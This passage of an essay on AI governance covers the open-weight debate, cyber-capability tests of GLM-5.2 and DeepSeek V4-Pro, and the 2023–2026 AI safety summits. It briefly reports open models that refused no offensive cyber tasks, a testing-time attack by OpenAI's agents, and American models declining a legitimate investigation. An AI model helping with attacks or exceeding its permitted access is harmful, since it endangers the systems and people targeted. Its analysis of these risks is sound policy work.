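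This answer is good on medicine but less satisfying on political power. Seger and colleagues wanted to control the companies through regulation, citizens' assemblies and boards that represent the public. Howard expected the licensing board to become "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Whether its members would serve the public depends on the country, and a government that already persecutes its opponents could not be trusted with that power.

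Both sides also argue from irreversibility. A government can restrict a model now and order its release later, but it cannot recall a published model. This favours caution when the evidence is unclear. Howard replies that a company or agency with sole access to a vastly superior AI might become too strong for any government to overrule. Waiting therefore has a large advantage only if governments keep the power to overrule whoever controls the AI.

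### Would it require surveillance?

Howard also argued that controls on development could not work without monitoring everybody's computer. Gamers own many graphics chips, and volunteers could connect them over the internet to train a large model. The only ways to enforce a limit would then be global surveillance and the bombing of data centres that Yudkowsky had proposed.

Howard's claim has so far been wrong about frontier training, because the strongest models still come from large data centres and gaming chips remain poorly suited to training on that scale. His case is much stronger for finished models. As of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year, according to Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*. A government could delay the spread of an ability by concentrating on developers, but to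 keep it out of private hands for good, it would soon have to find out what people were running at home.

Howard wanted to regulate the use of AI rather than its development. He proposed liability for harm, compulsory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection of places such as chemical laboratories. These measures are sensible for companies and professionals, but liability does little to deter a terrorist or a criminal in a country that will not prosecute. Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during testing, are evidence against that.

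### How much does one release add?

The two camps could at least agree to measure marginal risk, which is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines, textbooks and expert help. If an attacker could do as much damage without the model, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its abilities look alarming in a test.

Several groups tested what GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, could contribute to a cyberattack. AISI compared it with earlier models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One network had about 20 computers, and a complete attack on it required 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of a human expert's work.

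On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which customers had been able to use since February. Its skill was therefore not entirely new to the market, but attackers could now use it without a company watching. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

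By then, an attacker who wanted privacy could also use DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open-weight model. It was about as good on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, and its occasional refusals hardly hindered AISI's testers. It was also cheaper, at an estimated $1.19 for a long run on a simulated network, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 therefore added little for simple attacks but more for long ones, where it got as far as Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro fell well short. AISI's networks had no active defenders, so it is hard to tell how much real damage this made possible.

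The release also helped defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after American models had declined to help. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. A fair calculation of marginal risk has to subtract benefits like this one, which were hard to get elsewhere.

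The marginal risk of GLM-5.2 was probably modest. But it would look larger without V4-Pro as the comparison, and V4-Pro was available only because DeepSeek had released it two months earlier. If every developer compares its model with the last open one, each release can seem harmless while the total effect is large. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for one company's decision, but it is misleading for a policy on all open models, which should be compared with a world that has none. No single government can bring about that world, since an American ban on open weights would have left both of these Chinese models on the internet.

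### Preparing for the spread

Suleyman's view that useful technologies become cheap and end up everywhere raises the question of what to do when dangerous abilities arrive. At Bletchley, the roundtable on company policies mentioned the need for more resilience in "a world in which proliferation of capable AI systems is the norm". The summit was about frontier developers, and the participants made the remark only briefly, without saying what such resilience would consist of.

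Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, developed the idea that November in "My techno-optimism", an essay he later discussed with 80,000 Hours. He agreed with people like Andreessen that most technology improves life and that delaying it harms people, but he also agreed with those who feared AI that it might be an exception. He disliked how many plans in both camps involved "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained) in the hope that they would use it wisely.

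He named his alternative "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised or differential. He argued that people should speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would blunt an engineered virus whether or not its maker had used AI, and secure software would resist hackers of every kind. Such work needs no treaty and remains useful even if the feared catastrophe never comes, so, unlike most proposals of 2023, it has little downside if the fears prove wrong.

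Defensive acceleration depends on having time to respond. Buterin was encouraged by problems such as smog and damage to the ozone layer, which technology caused and better technology then reduced. Critics replied that those problems lasted for years and left people alive to solve them, while a superintelligent system that escaped control might leave no survivors. Defences such as air filtering would not help against such a system. The approach is therefore a much stronger answer to misuse than to loss of control, because defenders can at least guess what kind of attack to expect from people.

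By 2026 governments were reasoning similarly about cyberattacks. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare, inferred that the agencies no longer thought AI's offensive abilities could be kept in benign hands. Z.ai used the same language of defence, presenting its next model, GLM-5.3, as an "open shield" and offering to scan open-source projects for bugs. It acknowledged that it could not control what else people did with the weights.

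### How long do defenders have?

If dangerous abilities usually appear first in closed models, defenders have some time before everyone can use those abilities unsupervised. AISI calls this preparation time. Several groups have measured the lag between closed and open-weight models, which gives a rough estimate of how long defenders have.

| What they compared | When | How far open-weight models trailed |
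|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Overall ability, GLM-5.2 only, CAISI | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Overall ability, Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Cyber ability, AISI | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber ability, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

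These figures may slightly understate the lag in overall ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because public questions can end up in the training data. But AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

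Defenders should therefore expect a lag of roughly three to seven months, though ten would not be surprising. The lag could also change suddenly. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

A few months is long enough for only some defences. A software company can use a new closed model to find and fix flaws in its own code in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may need years to replace it. Attackers can also learn from repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the update reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox is open-source, so its developers' fixes can become public before the update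 does. For decades, publishing fixes this way helped defenders more than attackers because attackers needed time and skill to work backwards from a fix. Browser makers can respond by releasing updates sooner after the fixes become public.

### A head start in cryptography

In December 2026 the public learned that two companies had tried to give defenders such a head start. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had existed all along. The companies told the US government, which alluded to the discoveries in a warning on 2 December, and issued a joint statement three days later (Anthropic, 2026).

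The statement does not name the affected algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods either. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they have restricted access to the research. The companies did tell people to switch to the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but have brought it forward to the first half of 2027.

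According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat from the flaws, while the National Security Agency, in its own notice, described "a significant threat". Both assessments can be true if nobody else knows how to use the flaws yet but somebody eventually will.

How long that takes is the main uncertainty. If the two companies had put their models on sale on the day of the statement, and open-weight models trailed them in cryptography by the six to seven months Epoch AI found for cyber ability, a comparable open model would appear in June or July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expected to finish moving their own systems at about that time, and most banks, hospitals and government offices would not be ready. Withholding the models gives these institutions more time. But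 two laboratories made the discovery independently, so a third could as well, and the statement says that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The case also confirms part of Howard's warning. Two companies and the officials they consult now know where the internet's protection is weak, and nobody else can check their account or judge whether the delay is reasonable. Cryptographers normally trust a system because many people have tried in public to break it. Secrecy seems justified here, though. Publishing the methods would help attackers at once, and defenders can act without them because the advice to switch is the same whichever algorithm is at fault. However, if the weaknesses allow someone to decrypt messages, switching will not protect those an adversary has already recorded.

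## What governments said and signed in 2023

The governments with the most at stake in AI stated their positions in writing between 18 October and 2 November 2023. Nearly all accepted that AI could do very serious harm, and they wanted to work together. They disagreed about whether companies should face binding rules and which countries should help write them.

### Britain, the United States and the EU

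In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak quoted the Statement on AI Risk and warned that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over it, and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought governments had to act because the harm would be so great and so many leading developers were warning of it.

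Rishi Sunak wanted to start by testing models. He argued that companies were "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He announced an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, building on a taskforce that had already received £100 million. But he refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view overly bleak because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its risks.

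Each was right about a different kind of law. Governments could write rules on disclosure and liability immediately, but they need the kind of tests that Sunak's government was funding to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, spoke at the US embassy in London on the day the summit opened. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI could "endanger the very existence of humanity" and called for global action. She asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man when he loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a family when a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "AI safety" to cover all these dangers.

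Her definition put present harms on the agenda, but it made it less clear what governments need to do together. American courts and regulators don't need any other country's agreement to help the man who lost his health cover. But an engineered virus would cross borders, so a country's own precautions might not protect it.

Harris went further than Sunak in supporting regulation. She called the companies' voluntary commitments a first step and asked Congress to legislate, arguing that some technology companies put profit before the public when oversight is weak. She also hoped American policy would serve as a model for other countries.

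The European Union was already in the final stages of negotiating a law. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had quoted the Statement on AI Risk in her annual address that September. At Bletchley she called for "binding principled rules" and for public authorities with the power to intervene (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). She also wanted well-funded independent scientists, worldwide testing standards, routine reporting of serious incidents and an international alert system.

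She used aviation as her model, where investigators publish the causes of accidents and everyone learns from them. She argued that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers must above all act quickly when something goes wrong. This approach works for failures that people can correct, but not for an irreversible loss of control.

### The G7 code

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had been discussing AI since their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October their leaders called on developers to commit to a new code of conduct (G7, 2023).

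The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary and has eleven points. It is more specific about the dangers than most texts of that autumn. Developers should test whether a model could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or break into computers, and whether it could copy itself or train other models. They should also consider whether one event could set off a chain reaction that harms an entire city. The code also covers protecting model weights from theft, including by employees, and publishing a report on every significant new model.

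The G7 presented the code as guidance for companies to follow while governments developed more lasting rules, and said each jurisdiction could apply it in its own way. It also promised to develop ways of monitoring compliance. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme that makes companies' practices easier to compare but relies on the companies' own accounts of them.

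### China's initiative

China launched its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) on 18 October, at a forum in Beijing on its Belt and Road programme. The initiative refers to "unpredictable risks" and states that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity". It calls for AI to always remain under human control and for countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. Unlike Sunak and Harris, the Chinese government did not mention extinction or catastrophe.

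It supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI, a bigger step than anything Sunak proposed. It also called for domestic laws to develop gradually, alongside a system for testing AI according to its level of risk.

Much of the initiative is about access to AI. It states that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before the initiative was announced.

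Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, repeated these points at the summit's opening session. According to Reuters, he said China was willing to contribute to an international mechanism with global participation. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports that he also called for a testing and assessment system. His delegation wanted developing countries to have a greater say, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

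Two aims of China's initiative conflict. China wants AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it also wants AI technologies to be made public on open-source terms, which makes it impossible to trace every copy.

### India, Africa and Latin America

India's minister at Bletchley, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, disagreed with Sunak about when to regulate. In ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), he blamed governments for the toxicity and misinformation on social media because they had let innovation get ahead of regulation, and he did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. He wanted a "coalition of nations" to shape the rules, rather than one or two countries. IndiaAI (2023) reported that on the summit's second day he called for safety and trust for users and accountability for platforms. These measures mainly address harm to consumers.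 He called AI "the next big opportunity" and did not raise the risk of extinction.

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign the Bletchley Declaration (Condia, *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*). Brazil and Chile were the only signatories from Latin America. By signing, these five governments accepted the Declaration's language on catastrophe and cooperation, but they did not commit to a view on binding rules.

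Their later remarks are mostly about having a say. According to O Mundo Diplomático, Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that AI left uncontrolled in a few hands could seriously damage democracy. He asked for a process that properly represents developing countries. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, who had been at Bletchley, thought a global compact was possible if it reflected different cultures and languages, as she said in a panel discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*.

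| Government | Did it accept a risk of catastrophe? | Did it want joint action? | Did it want binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, but thought the worst cases unlikely | Yes, on science and testing | Not yet |
| United States | Yes, alongside present harms | Yes, including new international norms | Yes, through Congress |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, on standards, incidents and alerts | Yes |
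| G7 as a group | Yes, for weapons and self-copying models | Yes, through a shared code | Left to each member |
| China | Only in general terms, apart from the Declaration | Yes, through the UN and with equal rights | Gradually at home; open to a UN institution |
| India | Only by signing the Declaration | Yes, through a broad coalition | Yes, mainly to protect users |
| Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile | By signing the Declaration | By signing the Declaration | The Declaration left this open |

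### Should China have been there?

Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, criticised him for inviting China, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work with its allies. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, gave some support to her view of China in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), where he said China was using advanced research on computer vision for surveillance at home, somewhat contrary to the values it signed up to in international agreements.

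Sunak replied to Truss that a serious strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. After China signed the Declaration, he told the summit that those who had opposed inviting it, and those who had expected no agreement, "were wrong" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). His answer to Truss was good, since an agreement on frontier AI that leaves out one of the two main developers would protect nobody from that developer's mistakes. But China's signature was little evidence of whether it would accept an agreement that imposed real duties.

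Bill Drexel, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, doubted it. He told Henshall that American diplomats often found China putting its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. He also thought the latest chip controls came close to economic warfare. Robert Trager, who had helped design the proposed organisation for certifying countries, was more hopeful. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in 1968, when they agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

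Drexel suggested that if China's leaders decided export controls made it impossible to keep up, they might want strict international rules to slow the Americans. That reason has weakened as Chinese models have caught up.

### The scientists at Ditchley Park

Some scientists had already gone much further than their governments. In October 2023, a group from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and issued a joint statement. The signatories included Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China.

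They believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", in the English text reproduced in *On the UK Summit*. They asked governments to:

- require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents;
- make frontier developers submit to independent audits;
- set "red lines" that, if a system crossed them, would require its immediate shutdown, along with every copy;
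- make developers show, before release and for the most advanced models during training, that their systems would not cross those lines.

Meeting the last two demands would rule out publishing the weights of any model that might cross a red line. The Chinese signatories were therefore asking for something very hard to reconcile with their government's support for open-source AI.

It is hard to know how much influence they had at home. Yao had also helped write the October paper on extreme risks. Drexel told Henshall that public demands of this kind are uncommon in China, where the authorities do not usually welcome them. He thought officials might have approved the paper in advance. Approval could mean that officials shared the concerns in the paper, or that they saw a benefit in appearing to, such as more time for China's own AI development.

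### What the Declaration commits its signatories to

The Bletchley Declaration is much weaker than the Ditchley statement. The 28 countries and the EU that signed it recognised a "potential" for catastrophic harm but did not mention extinction. *On the UK Summit* regrets the omission but concludes that the word "catastrophic" "will have to do".

The text published by the UK government contains four main promises. The signatories would identify the risks they shared and study them together. Each would build its own "risk-based policies". They would support an international network of research on frontier safety. The fourth promise, to keep talking and meet again in 2024, is the only one with a date.

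The signatories reasoned that many of the risks are international, so countries can best deal with them by cooperating, but they did not conclude that countries need common rules. The Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and each government decides what is appropriate.

If a government learned that a company in its country was about to release a model that could help people design a pathogen, the Declaration would not require it to stop the release or even to warn the other signatories. The government could decide that action was not appropriate and still comply with the Declaration.

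*On the UK Summit* reads the text more generously, as creating two regimes in which countries would choose their own approach to ordinary AI but cooperate to contain the specific risks of frontier AI. The passage on cooperation supports that reading, but the signatories also promise "respective" policies in their agenda for frontier AI itself, so they kept their freedom of action there too.

The signatories set no limit on training, defined no threshold of danger and created no duty to report incidents. They provided for no inspections or penalties, and did not mention military AI or the release of model weights. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

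China and the United States would probably not both have signed a much stronger text that week. The vague one had some practical effect, because the countries at the summit agreed to the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. It did less to constrain governments. New Zealand joined in October 2024 without taking on any obligation that required a new law.

### The testing plan

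On 2 November a smaller group met to discuss testing. It included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, but not China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies or divisions: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

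The plan gave the main role to the government of the country where a company develops its model. That government would make sure outsiders tested the model for dangers to national security, public safety and society, before and after release. It would share the results with countries where people would use the model, if it could do so safely. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing staff, exchange experts and work towards common methods.

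Eight of the ten names on the list were American, so the United States would have to do most of the work. A country such as Singapore would depend largely on what American officials chose to share, although the plan recognised every government's responsibility to protect its own citizens.

Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding, though Sunak called it a "landmark agreement". In the text, governments only "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that tests happen, and "plan" to do the rest. The participants did not settle what should happen if a model failed a test. A government that found a serious danger could tell the company, but could not delay the release unless its own law gave it that power.

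The plan did lead to some tests. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Other governments copied the idea. In June 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced how such institutes were spreading and considered whether India needed one.

Leaving China's laboratories out of a testing group made little difference in 2023. Jeffrey Ding, an expert on Chinese technology, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes did better than Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese. The best Chinese models are now only months behind, and people around the world can download them, so a testing group without China misses much more.

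### The ideas put off until later

The chair's summary from the UK government lists eight more ambitious subjects for later summits. Several participants thought that companies' voluntary promises would eventually need legal force. Some suggested treating certain models as dangerous until their developers proved them safe, so that each would have to pass "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to limit how often a system could fail or surprise its operators. One suggestion was an infallible off switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The other subjects were open-source models, interference in elections, and fair access to AI's benefits.

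Requiring companies to prove that their AI is safe would have been the biggest change, since it would have moved the burden of proof from governments to companies, as Bengio wanted. Participants in the roundtable on what scientists should do agreed that the burden should stay with the companies selling AI, according to the UK government's notes. But neither the Declaration nor the testing plan required any company to prove its AI was safe.

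Participants in another roundtable, chaired by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wanted companies to have better safety policies in place within "months, not years", and stressed that these did not replace government standards and regulation. Donelan's own government was in no hurry to regulate. The summit made good progress on questions that companies and governments could answer voluntarily, but postponed those that would require them to give up power.

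### Present harms and missing people

Many critics thought the summit focused on the wrong dangers. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* objected to its emphasis on speculative catastrophes over harm AI was already doing. Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023) reported trade unions' complaints that Sunak's light regulation was failing to protect workers from exploitation.

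Others objected to the guest list, which excluded employees whom an algorithm might dismiss but could include the heads of companies selling such algorithms. In an open letter published just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, called it a missed opportunity and a closed-door event, and argued that it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

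The summit's defenders had a fairly good answer to criticism of its agenda. In the chair's summary, the UK government described work on frontier risks and work on existing harms as "not mutually exclusive", and listed other bodies already working on existing harms, such as the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The summit also held a roundtable on AI's effects on society, which participants called "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", a phrase at least as strong as any in the Declaration. According to UK government notes, ministers raised concerns on the second day about deepfakes in the many elections due in 2024.

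The answer about the guest list was weaker. The summit had room for about 150 people, and the government had held discussions with a wider group beforehand. A small meeting can help rival governments talk frankly, but the participants discussed not only bioweapons but also hiring, policing and public services, where the people affected know things that ministers and executives do not. The summit's own roundtable on science concluded that "many voices" still needed to be heard.

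One lasting practical response to the charge of exclusion is AI for Development, an £80 million programme that the UK and its partners announced at Bletchley to support responsible AI in Africa. According to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*, the programme has since expanded to Asia, and David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, has announced support for AI in more than 40 African languages and a computing cluster at the University of Cape Town. These efforts give people more access to the technology but no more influence over how frontier companies build it.

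### Seoul and Paris

The next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, went a little further than Bletchley. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons or evades human oversight. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

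This was a version of the "gates" from the Bletchley list, except that companies would build and operate them themselves. Governments had hoped to have proposals for common thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the summit produced no agreement on them.

France changed the focus of the summits when it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen credited the earlier meetings with laying the groundwork for safety and said this one was "focused on action". She announced a plan to raise €200 billion to invest in AI.

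About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government gave almost the opposite reason. It said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

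### Two institutes with new names

Three days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The change therefore moved the institute away from the social harms that Bletchley's critics cared about most, though it still studies loss of control.

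In June 2025, the United States renamed its own institute, which Harris had announced in London, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

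In both countries, much of the technical testing continued after the change. The British institute measured how far open-weight models lagged in cyber ability, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. But CAISI now has two roles that can conflict. If another country proposes to restrict an American model because of a danger CAISI has found, CAISI would have evidence supporting the restriction and instructions to resist unnecessary restrictions.

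### Delhi and after

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. By the end of the summit, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and supported wider access to the technology. The commitments were voluntary.

| Summit | Main text open to all participants | Signatories | UK | US | China |
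|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, plus international bodies | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Delhi declaration | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Signed |

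The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, while catastrophic risk went from a central topic to a minor one. One reason is that the later hosts wanted to discuss investment, jobs and access, which matter to many more countries than frontier safety does. The summits were also never meant to produce binding law, so governments could change the agenda without breaking any agreement.

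American policy changed the most. In 2023 Harris wanted to "create new rules and norms" with other countries. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a senior technology adviser to President Trump, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. As head of the American delegation in Delhi, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still signed the Delhi declaration, which suggests that the text would do little to constrain it.

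China's position has hardly changed. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 again called for a central role for the UN and more help for developing countries, and its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would be a permanent body for pursuing those ideas. China gives up little by supporting global governance as long as nobody proposes to inspect its laboratories. The proposal also gives China a useful contrast with American chip controls.

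Despite these differences, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI incidents directly. If those talks produce the first working arrangement for frontier risks, only two countries will have written it, which Chandrasekhar argued against at Bletchley.
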